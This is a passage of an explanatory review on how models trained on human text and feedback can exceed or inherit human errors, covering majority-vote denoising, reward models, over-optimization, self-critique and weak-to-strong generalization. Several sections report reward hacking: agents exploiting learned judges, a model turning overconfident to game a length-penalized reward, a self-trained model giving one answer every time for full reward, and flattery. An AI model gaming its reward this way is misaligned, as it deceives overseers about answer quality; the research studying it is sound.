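In a simpler simulation, five labellers sorted points into ten classes, each using a slightly wrong rule of their own. A model trained on their labels beat the best of them when their rules differed enough and the temperature was low. Each labeller repeated the same errors every time, but the others didn't share them. So a vote can remove one person's systematic errors as long as other people make different ones, while averaging that person's own answers can't.

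### A hundred sources who each know a fifth of the facts

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the vote under more controlled conditions. They took a network of facts with the structure of real data from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced all the names with fictional ones so that a model could not have learned the answers beforehand. Each simulated source had a fixed share of the facts right and the rest wrong, with another person, country or occupation in place of the correct one. The researchers generated short paragraphs from each source's version of the facts and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on them.

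With 100 sources who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single source. The arithmetic is similar to that of the ten specialists. About 20 sources agree on the right answer and the other 80 scatter over many wrong ones, so the right answer is usually the most common, though far from a majority.

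Abreu and colleagues call this *skill denoising*. It requires the sources to cover the same questions and to make uncorrelated errors. The researchers made the errors uncorrelated by drawing them independently for each simulated source. Real people's errors are more likely to be correlated, because people read the same newspapers and go to the same schools.

### When people share a mistake

Suppose 40% of people answer a question correctly, 35% give one wrong answer and 25% give another. The correct answer is the most probable one, so low-temperature sampling always gives it. If instead 45% answer correctly and the other 55% share one misconception, the same method always gives the wrong answer.

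By the formula above, a model that has learned these probabilities exactly answers correctly this often:

| Temperature | 40% right, errors split 35 and 25 | 45% right, 55% share one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 12% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

More people know the right answer to the second question, yet the model does worse on it. Lowering the temperature turns a mistake that 55% of people make into one that the model makes every time. More data would only confirm the 55%. The model has no way to tell the cases apart either, because all it has in each case is a set of answers and their frequencies. Denoising therefore assumes that the truth is more common than any single error. (Models can exaggerate biases that people share in moral choices, too.)

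How often the assumption fails depends on the question. Abreu and colleagues write that non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote can't always be relied on, but they did not measure this in real people. The best-known evidence comes from *TruthfulQA* (2021), for which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans compiled 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. They called false answers that a model learns from human text *imitative falsehoods*.

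The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models do better on most tests, but here they were generally less truthful than smaller ones. The better predictors of human text were also better at reproducing what people wrongly believe. The researchers had chosen many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, so the 58% is not an estimate of how often models repeat misconceptions in ordinary use.

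Later models do better, but better prediction does not seem to be the main reason. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the model was only slightly better than its predecessor on these questions after learning to predict text, but improved a great deal after further training on human feedback. Presumably the training text already contained the correct answers, and the feedback taught the model to prefer them. High scores by newer models are harder to interpret, because the questions and answers have been public since 2021 and a model may have memorized them.

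### Giving more weight to those who know

People don't write equally about every subject. Lawyers write a large share of the text about law, which can protect a model from misconceptions that most people hold. Abreu and colleagues call this effect *skill selection*.

The proof of Proposition 1 assumes that every source is equally likely to answer every question, so it does not cover people who write mostly about their own field. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each scores 60%. If each wrote half of the text in both fields, a model that answers in proportion to probability (a temperature of 1) would also score 60%. But if each writes 90% of the text in their own field, the model scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30%, or 84%, without any vote, which is better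 than either of them.

For two sources a and b, Abreu and colleagues proved that transcendence of this kind requires

average over questions x of [rₐ(x) − r_b(x)] · [g(a | x) − g(b | x)] > 0

where rₐ(x) is how well source a answers question x, and g(a | x) is the probability that a text on x comes from a. In words, whoever writes more about a question must also tend to be the one who answers it better.

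In the experiment on selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each simulated source its own areas of expertise. They also varied how strictly the sources kept to what they knew. In the least strict version, sources wrote down facts from areas they had mastered five times as often as facts from areas they knew nothing about. With enough sources, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect even when each source knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, and it rose as the sources became stricter. But the sources still seem to have made their errors independently, so the experiment did not show that selection can correct a misconception that most of them share.

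Outside the laboratory, the condition probably fails where it matters most. Popular misconceptions are usually about subjects such as diet or colds, which ordinary people write about far more than specialists do. A model may still be able to tell a medical reference work from a forum post by its style. If so, it can give the correct answer, but someone has to get it to answer like the reference work.

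### Answers that no source knew

Denoising and selection both recover an answer that at least one source already had. Zhang and colleagues found that the model made fewer errors, but they do not claim that it reasoned in a new way. They tell readers worried about superintelligent AI that the denoising effect "does not offer any evidence for a model being able to produce novel solutions" beyond the reach of a human expert.

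The third mode in Abreu and colleagues' taxonomy is *skill generalization*, in which a model can answer questions that none of the people it learned from could. Suppose one person knows that Ilsa was born in Torvale, and another knows that the mayor of Torvale is Benn. Neither can name the mayor of Ilsa's birthplace, but a model that has learned from both might. It must have learned a general way of joining facts, which Abreu and colleagues argue will happen when joining them is simpler than memorizing every combination.

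The researchers trained a billion-parameter language model on single facts from every source and up to 80,000 combinations of facts that each lay within one source's knowledge. They then tested it on combinations that no source could have known. With all 80,000 examples, the model answered 34% correctly, against 20% for simple shortcuts such as naming whatever occurs most often with the relation. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples, but that number is limited by how many combinations each source knows. Varying the wording of the single facts raised accuracy to 37%.

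Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to more than 60%. As Abreu and colleagues observe, a model that first writes "Torvale" has turned the problem back into selection, because some source knew each of the two remaining facts. This suggests that much of what looks new in a model's answers could come from combining steps that different people had already taken. The results can still be useful, and perhaps no single person could have reached them. But if everyone is wrong about who the mayor is, the model will also name the wrong mayor. The taxonomy also leaves out discovery, which means acquiring knowledge that none of the sources held even in pieces. Abreu and colleagues leave that to future work.

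### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

So far the sources have limited what the model can know. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), written shortly after the release of GPT-4, argues that the task of predicting text has no such limit, so a system trained on human text need not stop at the intelligence of the people who wrote it.

His clearest example uses a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a code and is easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse. Suppose a web page lists codes, each followed by the original text. The person who made the page started with the text and computed the code, but a model that reads from left to right sees the code first and would have to reverse it to predict the text. Predicting the page may therefore be too hard for any human, even though anyone can write one.

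Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, and its authors only had to write down what they saw. A model can predict that section accurately only if it can predict how the experiment turned out. A person may also spend hours on a few lines of verse that the model has to predict immediately. Better prediction therefore keeps lowering the training error well after the model has become as capable as the people who wrote the text.

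Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes. An actress who knows someone well enough to reproduce their errors on stage is less error-prone than that person. Likewise, a model that predicts which wrong answer a person will give might well be able to produce the right one.

However much the actress knows, the audience still hears the errors. Similarly, a model that predicts human answers perfectly will also output the wrong ones, which is the mimicry Christiano described. Greater ability inside the model only helps if somebody finds a way to get it to produce something other than the most likely human continuation, and the argument doesn't supply one.

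Tom Shlomi, a commenter, suggested using text that gives the outcome before the events that led to it. If records of chess games begin by naming the winner, a good enough predictor could play very strongly when given a record that begins by announcing that White wins. Another commenter, titotal, doubted that this would go far, because a model trained on human games would mostly be modeling the psychology of human players, and Stockfish, which is built to win, would easily beat it. Shlomi's method may also lead the predictor to choose risky moves that work only against opponents who make the usual human mistakes, because White often wins through Black's blunders.

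Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that such a model is best seen as a predictor, and that it would become much smarter than people in the limit. But he questioned how much one can infer from the difficulty of the task. If you play rock paper scissors and see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form, playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, which may be harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Winning a third of the time is still unimpressive, because a program can do that by choosing moves at random.

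Christiano thought it more important to ask where a model's useful ability comes from. A model could predict the outcome of a news story directly, or it could predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second method gives better forecasts, part of the model's ability consists of reasoning steps it copied from people. He expected AI to transform the world well before models came close to perfect prediction, so he regarded the balance between the two methods as an empirical question.

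Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, made the objection that bears most directly on human error. A real model has limited computing power and will use it where it improves prediction most. Reproducing the process that causes someone's systematic errors often takes less computation than any other way of predicting them. Their random errors are essentially unpredictable, so a model gains little by trying to predict them.

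If Kulveit is right, the actress is a poor analogy for models of ordinary size, because they have learned the faulty reasoning itself and may not have separately learned the correct answer. Lowering the temperature would then remove the random errors but leave the systematic ones, as in the case of the 55%.

### Can a model imitate learning itself?

People also get better with practice. Christiano's lookup table would include whatever a person does after ten more years of study, so a perfect imitation of a person would keep improving. Whether a real model can learn this ability from examples is disputed.

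Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, tried to show that a predictor can outperform the source of its training data. They ran reinforcement learning programs on many small tasks and recorded each program's history, from its clumsy first attempts to its final skill. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each next action from a long stretch of the preceding history. Because the actions improve over time, the transformer has to predict the improvement to be accurate.

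The researchers then froze the model's internal settings, or weights, and gave it new tasks, such as finding an invisible goal in a dark room. It could still see the record of its own attempts. Laskin and colleagues report that it improved from one attempt to the next and needed less experience than the programs it had learned from. A comparison model trained only on expert play did poorly at choosing among ten slot machines. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) also describes the method as imitating a learning algorithm that first explores and then exploits what has worked.

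Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, considers this line of research misleading. In discussing a later paper of the same kind, he compared the result to watching a friend beat the final enemy in a video game after twenty attempts, then beating it yourself in two. You have learned how to beat that enemy, which is different from learning how your friend learns. Similarly, if a model has already seen the winning strategy, improving faster than its teacher did is not evidence that it copied the teacher's learning process.

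He proposed a test in which researchers would stop recording the teacher well before it reached its best performance, train the model on the incomplete history, and see whether the model kept improving past anything in its data. A commenter who defended the research thought that one paper contained such a result, but later conceded that he had misread the graph. He still believed that other experiments, in which models adapted to quite different tasks, were harder to explain away.

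Byrnes also imagines removing everything connected with linear algebra from a language model's training text, then giving the trained model several textbooks on the subject to read. He predicts that it could not answer difficult questions that go beyond the textbooks, though he says nobody has tried this. A person would learn the subject over some weeks as their brain changed. The model's weights would stay the same, so it would have to make sense of the textbooks afresh for each word it wrote, in a limited number of processing steps, even though the later concepts in linear algebra depend on a long chain of earlier ones.

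One critic replied that the model could write explanations for itself and build on them. Byrnes answered that such notes are like another textbook, which the model must again understand from scratch. The critic agreed that current models are bad at this kind of learning, but thought that further training might teach them to write notes they could absorb quickly. Another commenter argued that the limit comes from the transformer's design, so training could not remove it, but a network with a different kind of memory might still learn to learn by imitation.

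The achievements of recent language models can't settle whether a model trained only to predict human text can outperform the people who wrote it, because developers now train their models in other ways too. In a 2024 review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader already called the question academic because developers were adding so much other training. Much of that training begins with people judging a model's answers instead of writing their own.

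## Learning to judge instead of to act: reward models and self-critique

In a comment on Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, published in January 2020, someone asked why the field paid so little attention to ordinary supervised learning, in which people label examples for a system to learn from. The person who replied repeated that the hard part is outperforming people, but described a way to do it. People could train a model to evaluate situations as well as they do, then have an agent try to bring about whatever the model rated highly. The agent might outperform people if they are better at evaluating situations than at creating good ones, which the replier thought was plausible.

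Christiano's argument is mostly about people's actions, whereas this system would learn from their judgments. A perfect model of someone's judgments will still copy their errors of judgment, but it doesn't have to share their clumsiness, lack of time or inability to think of a good answer.

### A backflip that nobody could demonstrate

Christiano, Leike and colleagues had already tested the idea in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) by training a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. People can't easily demonstrate the movements of such a body, and it is unclear how to write a reward function for a backflip, but anyone can see which of two attempts looks more like one.

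The robot began by moving more or less at random. A program picked pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and showed them to a person. The person chose the better clip, called the two equal or said they couldn't be compared. A neural network learned to predict these choices by giving every moment of a clip a score, and reinforcement learning trained the robot to earn high scores. These steps ran at the same time, so the person kept judging the robot's latest behaviour.

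After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes the comparisons as 900 bits of feedback, which is about as much information as 112 characters of plain text.

The scoring network is a *reward model*, trained on human judgments to score outputs as the judges would. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) turned the method into a research programme in the same month that Shah reposted Christiano's argument. It splits the problem of getting an agent to do what its user wants into two parts: learning a reward function from the user's feedback, and training the agent to maximize that function. Developers of language models use the same method, but with people comparing two written answers instead of two clips.

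Christiano and colleagues also tried the method on tasks that already had a programmed reward, which they hid from the learner. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. In the driving game *Enduro*, human feedback worked better than the game's own score. An agent that moves at random rarely overtakes another car, but the raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking. The method helps only as far as people can tell which behaviour is better. In *Qbert*, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

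### What the scoring formula assumes about mistakes

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Training adjusts the network until the choices that people actually made are as probable as possible under the formula. It is the Boltzmann-rational model of choice again, with only two options. Turned round, it gives the difference in score that best explains how often people prefer A:

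r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

The formula includes a model of human error, since it assumes that people tend to prefer the better answer and make more mistakes when two answers are close. Christiano and colleagues added the assumption that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes press the wrong button even when the difference is obvious.

Suppose a rater picks the more accurate of two answers 75% of the time and errs at random otherwise. A reward model fitted to these choices scores the more accurate answer higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. If the model assumes that 10% of choices are coin flips, the difference is ln 3.5, or about 1.25. Either way, a system that always chooses the higher-scoring answer is right every time, even though the rater is wrong one time in four and nobody marked which choices were mistakes.

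Now suppose the same rater also prefers long answers. When two answers are equally accurate and one is 200 words longer, they pick the longer one 99 times out of 100. The extra 200 words therefore add ln 99, or about 4.6, to the score. If the two effects add up, a long inaccurate answer scores about 3.5 more than a short accurate one. The rater's preference for length counts for about four times as much as their knowledge because they apply it more consistently. If they picked the longer answer every time, the best-fitting score difference would be infinite, and only the usual restraints on training would keep it finite.

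More comparisons would only confirm the preference for longer answers. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they can't show whether the rater values length or is wrongly impressed by it. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a correction for length, acknowledges that people often have good reasons to prefer detailed answers, which tend to be longer. Deciding how much of the preference to remove therefore requires a normative assumption.

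Combining raters creates another difficulty. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the formula's best fit is to score all three answers equally.

The preference for length varies between systems. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) notes that preference models often favour longer answers even when the extra text adds little, and bulleted lists where prose would suit the question better. (A model trained on such preferences can also learn to flatter users by reinforcing their biases.) *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five language models as judges by giving them answers with and without padding. Three preferred the padded version, while Claude slightly preferred the original. The same three recognised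 most or all of the cases where a shorter answer had left something out, so they weren't judging by length alone. In tests on mathematics questions, *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favoured verbose answers, while state-of-the-art ones can overcorrect and penalize them.

### A higher ceiling

Suppose a model writes answers as well as the person it imitates, and each answer has a 60% chance of being right. For each question, it writes several answers and submits the one a reward model scores highest, a method called *best-of-N sampling*. If the person's errors of judgment are random, a reward model trained on enough of their comparisons will average the errors out and always score a right answer above a wrong one. But if the person also has a bias that makes wrong answers look better on one question in five, the reward model will always score wrong answers higher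 on those questions.

| Candidates per question | Right, if errors of judgment are random | Right, with the bias | Right on the affected questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 74% | 36% |
| 5 | 99% | 81% | 8% |
| 20 | 100% | 80% | 0% |

The system outperforms the person in both cases, so learning to judge gets past the limit on imitation. With the bias, however, it can't get much beyond 80%, the share of questions on which the person's judgment favors the right answer. David Silver and Richard Sutton cite this ceiling to argue for training on experience instead of human ratings. On the questions affected by the bias, the system does worse than the person, who would have written the right answer 60% of the time, because choosing among more candidates discards those right answers.

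The method therefore assumes that people make systematic errors in judging less often than they make errors in acting. This is plausible for backflips but less plausible for a tax reform whose effects take twenty years to appear, since someone who can't design a good one may be no better at recognising one.

### When a system optimizes hard against a learned judge

A reward model also makes errors of its own because it learns from a limited number of comparisons, and a thorough search for high-scoring answers will find them. If one answer in 1,000 gets an undeserved top score, the highest-scoring of 10 candidates will be such an answer about 1% of the time, but the highest-scoring of 8,192 almost always will be.

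*Over-optimization* occurs when the score keeps rising while the true quality stalls or falls. Christiano and colleagues saw it in 2017 when they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. An agent playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same sequence of movements in extremely long volleys. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevented this, because raters could see the strange behaviour and mark it down. Fresh comparisons are also the obvious remedy for language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of such failures, reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimization, but that each round helps less than the one before.

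Researchers measure how hard a system has optimized by its *divergence*, K, which is how far its answers have moved from the original model's. For best-of-N sampling, the usual formula is K = ln N − (N − 1)/N, so choosing the best of 8,192 answers gives a divergence of about 8. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2023 that true quality at first rises in proportion to the square root of K and then declines. They had no equally simple formula for how the result depends on the amount of human feedback.

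Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model, they prove that the gain in true quality is at most roughly

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(pM)})

where σ is how much answers vary in quality, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If K is the smaller, the system could still gain by optimizing harder. Once K exceeds ln(pM), the comparisons contain no more information about which answer is best, and further optimization risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

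M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers. In the simplified model, the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so the comparisons give no information about answers outside that set. The most anyone could do is choose the best answer in the set. The logarithm appears because the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(ln M) by only about 40%.

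Independence is unrealistic, because a reward model is useful when it can score answers unlike those it has seen. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the law on real reward models. A 70-billion-parameter model stood in for the human raters and supplied the "true" quality of every answer. Much smaller reward models learned from its comparisons and then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. For the smallest reward model, the square-root-of-logarithm curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true quality reached, a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, and a straight line explained 57.1%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that returns diminish sharply than that they follow the law's exact curve.

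In one version of the experiment, random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels. The trend held, though the fit was a little looser. This agrees with the calculation for the rater who errs a quarter of the time, but because the noise was random, it doesn't show how systematic error would affect the trend. A 70-billion-parameter model that grades consistently is also much easier to learn from than a crowd of people.

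If researchers know of a systematic error, they can try to subtract it. The correction would be an explicit model of human error, which Christiano said was necessary, but it would cover only one mistake. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this with the bias toward long answers in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model against a reward model and deducted points for every token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote.

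The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. Training against the same reward model without the length penalty had none of these effects. The penalty probably had them because hedging takes words, and reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that sound confident. Once longer answers no longer raised the score, sounding confident was the next best way to raise it. Some of the lost accuracy might have a simpler cause, such as answers becoming too short, although scores on a multiple-choice test did not change.

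Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, and they prove that the usual tests can't detect it. Researchers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but training then produces different answers, and the new bias shows up only in those. Even if the researchers know the true quality of every answer in the set, no score computed from that set alone can show whether a bias was removed or replaced by another. To tell, they would have to examine the trained system's answers and track several biases at once. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough to show that the correction had worked.

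They also retested a published correction for length, which cut the average correlation between length and score across all answers from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, the four strongest reward models now gave higher scores to shorter answers, and for three of them this bias was larger than the original one. Correctly modelling one error still leaves the reward model's other errors in place, and a strong optimizer will tend to exploit them.

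### Why a judge may be easier to learn

The *generation–verification gap* is the difference between how well a person or model produces answers and how well it judges them. For example, filling in a sudoku takes much longer than checking a completed one. Computer scientists widely believe that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find.

People can often judge work better than they can produce it, which is how their feedback can contain more skill than their own work. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use a different gap, between how hard it is for a neural network to learn to judge and how hard it is to learn to write, to try to explain why developers use a reward model at all. A simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly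 to make the answers people preferred more probable. Both methods start from the same human comparisons. A reward model can lose information from these comparisons but not add any, and answers that the system writes for itself add no new human judgments. Swamy and colleagues proved that, under idealized conditions, both methods produce the same policy.

In practice they don't. In an experiment on summarizing Reddit posts, Swamy and colleagues trained a reward model and a language model from the same starting point and on the same comparisons. The language model then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers trained the language model on the best and worst. GPT-4o, another language model, rated the resulting summaries better than those from direct training. The advantage stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points when the researchers varied the amount of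 data.

The researchers looked for evidence against several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of posts made almost no difference, which suggests that the additional answers didn't help simply because there were more of them. The reward model's advantage also remained when all the comparisons came from a single source, which suggests that it didn't come from more varied data.

The remaining explanation is that a good judge of summaries is simpler than a good writer of them, so a network can learn to judge from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the ways of writing that some simple judge would rate best, while direct training has to search all ways of writing. One piece of evidence is that a reward model much smaller than the language model picked summaries about as well as a reward model of the same size as the language model.

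This explanation also predicts that the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, which require hardly any planning, and the advantage shrank to about one percentage point. They also scored summaries by how many words they shared, in the same order, with a particular human-written summary. A judge would then need to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. The reward model gave no advantage in this test. Two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve, but in the word-matching test a second round of direct training still raised the score slightly, so the model had not reached its limit there.

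These experiments compare two ways of learning from human preferences. Swamy and colleagues extend the conclusion to imitation of human writing by analogy and by citing related work. They expect the advantage to disappear with unlimited data, because a system could then learn the best way of writing directly from examples. So the gap they describe, between learning to judge and learning to write, explains how a system gets closer to what its raters prefer when feedback is scarce. Whether the raters prefer the right things depends on how much better people are at judging than at acting. A reward model can be simple and still wrong, for example if it gives longer answers higher scores.

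### Letting the model criticize itself

If judging is easier than writing for a language model too, the model could judge its own work. In the usual loop, a developer prompts the model to draft an answer, then to list the draft's faults, and then to rewrite the draft to fix them. The developer can give the user the revision, or train the model on its revisions so that it writes better first drafts.

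In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used self-critique to train a model. The model answered harmful requests, criticized its answers against written principles and revised them, and the researchers trained it on the revisions. In a later stage, a model compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and these comparisons replaced human ratings of harmlessness. People still wrote the principles and judged helpfulness.

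Having a model make comparisons using written principles removes some human errors, such as those caused by boredom after 500 comparisons or by disagreement about what the instructions mean. But if the model misreads a principle, it will make the same systematic error in a great many comparisons, whereas a group of people might have made scattered errors. The principles may also be mistaken, although people can read and dispute a page of principles more easily than they can inspect a hundred thousand ratings.

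William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI gave the critiques to human raters instead. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), they found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. Critiques could correct systematic errors that averaging can't, because they can point out an omission that every rater overlooked. The models still seemed able to detect some flaws that their critiques left out.

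OpenAI later trained a model to find faults in computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues reported that it caught more bugs than the contractors they had hired to review code, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones. A rater who trusts the critic too much can still end up with errors they wouldn't otherwise have made. (Some researchers would have an opponent write the criticism, which is the idea behind debate.)

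### Why a second look can make answers worse

A model that reviews its own work gets no new information about the question. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues asked models to solve reasoning problems, review their solutions and answer again. On a set of grade-school math problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. Some earlier studies had reported improvements, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This kept the model from replacing right answers with wrong ones, but in ordinary use nobody can tell it which answers are right.

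A little arithmetic shows why self-correction is hard. Suppose a model is right a share *a* of the time. On review it fixes a share *f* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *b* of its right ones. Its accuracy rises only if

f / b > a / (1 − a)

The more accurate a model is, the better it must be at telling its right answers from its wrong ones if reviewing them is not to lower its accuracy. A model that is right half the time gains if it corrects a larger share of its wrong answers than the share of its right answers it changes to wrong ones. At 80% accuracy, the first share must be more than four times the second, and at 95.5%, more than 21 times.

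Self-judgment works better when the model chooses between several finished answers instead of rewriting one. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Yuda Song and colleagues measured how much models gain on the same kind of problems by filtering their own solutions. With the simplest verification method, the relative gain in the Qwen-1.5 family was 7.46% for the 7-billion-parameter model, −6.09% for the 14-billion model and 4.61% for the 72-billion model. When the models reasoned before giving a verdict, the gains were 3.98%, 1.79% and 3.43%. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, gained nothing with any method. Filtering therefore often helps, but only modestly, and larger models don't reliably gain more.

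Swamy and colleagues saw a similar pattern with summaries. Their directly trained language model could improve its results by ranking its own summaries, but a separately trained reward model ranked them significantly better. A model that drafts and judges with the same weights is likely to overlook the mistakes it is most inclined to make. It can catch slips such as a dropped minus sign, but if it has learned from millions of people that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, its critique will probably repeat the claim.

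Models may fail to correct their own errors partly because they learn from text that people have published, which usually leaves out false starts. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Ken Tsui planted errors in models' answers. Fourteen open models without special training in reasoning often failed to correct an error in their own answer, although they corrected the same error when it appeared in the user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of these failures, so the models evidently had the knowledge to correct themselves but did not use it.

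Reasoning models, which developers train to produce long chains of thought before answering, write "wait" unprompted and go back over their work. In *First Try Matters* (2025), Liwei Kang and colleagues examined what eight such models did after first reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. The models mostly confirmed that answer and seldom changed it. Training on examples with more of this reflection raised accuracy, but mainly by making the first answer correct more often. The study looked only at what came after the first complete answer, so the models may have caught many errors before then.

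### Agreement with oneself is not accuracy

A model that keeps confirming its answers becomes more consistent, which is easy to mistake for becoming more accurate. Suppose a model answers each question ten times, and a change to its training raises the average number of times it gives the same answer from six to nine. The higher agreement rate doesn't establish that the change helped, because the model could be repeating wrong answers.

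One common technique has the model solve a problem many times and submit the answer it reaches most often. Because all the samples come from one model, this vote, like low-temperature sampling, removes random slips but not a wrong answer that the model gives more often than the right one. Self-critique that only preferred familiar-looking answers would do much the same thing but use more compute.

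In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Sheikh Shafayat, Fahim Tajwar and colleagues had a model solve each mathematics problem several times and rewarded every solution that matched its majority answer, so they didn't need to know the correct answers. At first this worked about as well as training on the correct answers. The majority answer is right more often than a single attempt, so moving towards it raises accuracy. With longer training, however, the model learned to earn the full reward by giving the same answer every time, whether or not it was right, and its accuracy collapsed.

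## Learning from labels that contain mistakes

A model trained on a weaker model's answers often becomes more accurate than the weaker model, even though the best way to fit those answers is to copy them, mistakes included. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named this effect and measured it in language models in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023).

The researchers wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. With the models they had, they used a small model in place of the person and a large one in place of the superhuman system. As in Christiano's argument, a large model that fitted the small model's labels perfectly would only reproduce the small model's judgments, so it can do better only by departing from the labels where they are wrong.

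### Measuring how much of the gap a student closes

For each task, the researchers fine-tune a small model on correct answers (fine-tuning is further training for a particular task) and have it label new examples. A large model, the student, then trains on these labels. Another copy of the large model trains on correct labels, which shows how well the student could have done. Its accuracy is the *strong ceiling*. The *performance gap recovered* is

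(student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

In an image-recognition experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 network that classified 56.6% of the images correctly. A student built on DINO, a much better vision model, reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore closed 7.6 points, or about 42%, of the 18.3-point gap between AlexNet and the student trained on correct labels.

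A value of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a value of 1 means the faulty labels did it no harm. Calculating the value requires knowing the correct answers, so researchers can use it only in experiments on questions that people can already answer.

### Language tasks, chess and human ratings

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. On 22 sets of language questions, on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, students almost always outperformed their supervisors. They recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half.

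On chess puzzles, students could recover over 40% of the gap when the supervisor was not far behind them, but almost none of it with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, a larger student recovered a smaller share. Burns and colleagues got better results by training a series of models, each on puzzles labelled by a somewhat smaller one. In early tests, this method helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on human ratings.

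The worst results came from the human ratings, which OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students learning to predict these ratings usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This task is also the closest to how developers use human judgment, and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback will probably work poorly for superhuman models. They could not yet explain why the results were worse than on language tasks.

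One way to try to avoid faulty labels is to train only on questions that people find easy. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess, training models on correct solutions to easy puzzles. On puzzles rated above 2000, the training left the models' performance about the same or slightly worse. In the equivalent test on language tasks, however, large models often performed well after training only on easy examples.

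### Why a student can reject its teacher's errors

Suppose a small model labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and gets 20% of them wrong because it misses sarcasm. A large model is then trained on these labels. It can already tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, since this helped it predict text, and that distinction agrees with 80% of the labels. To match the rest, it would also have to learn which reviews the small model misreads. In a short training run, it may learn to apply the distinction it already knows without learning to copy the small model's mistakes. On this account, the large model learns almost nothing about reviews from the labels. They only indicate which of the many things it knows is relevant to the task.

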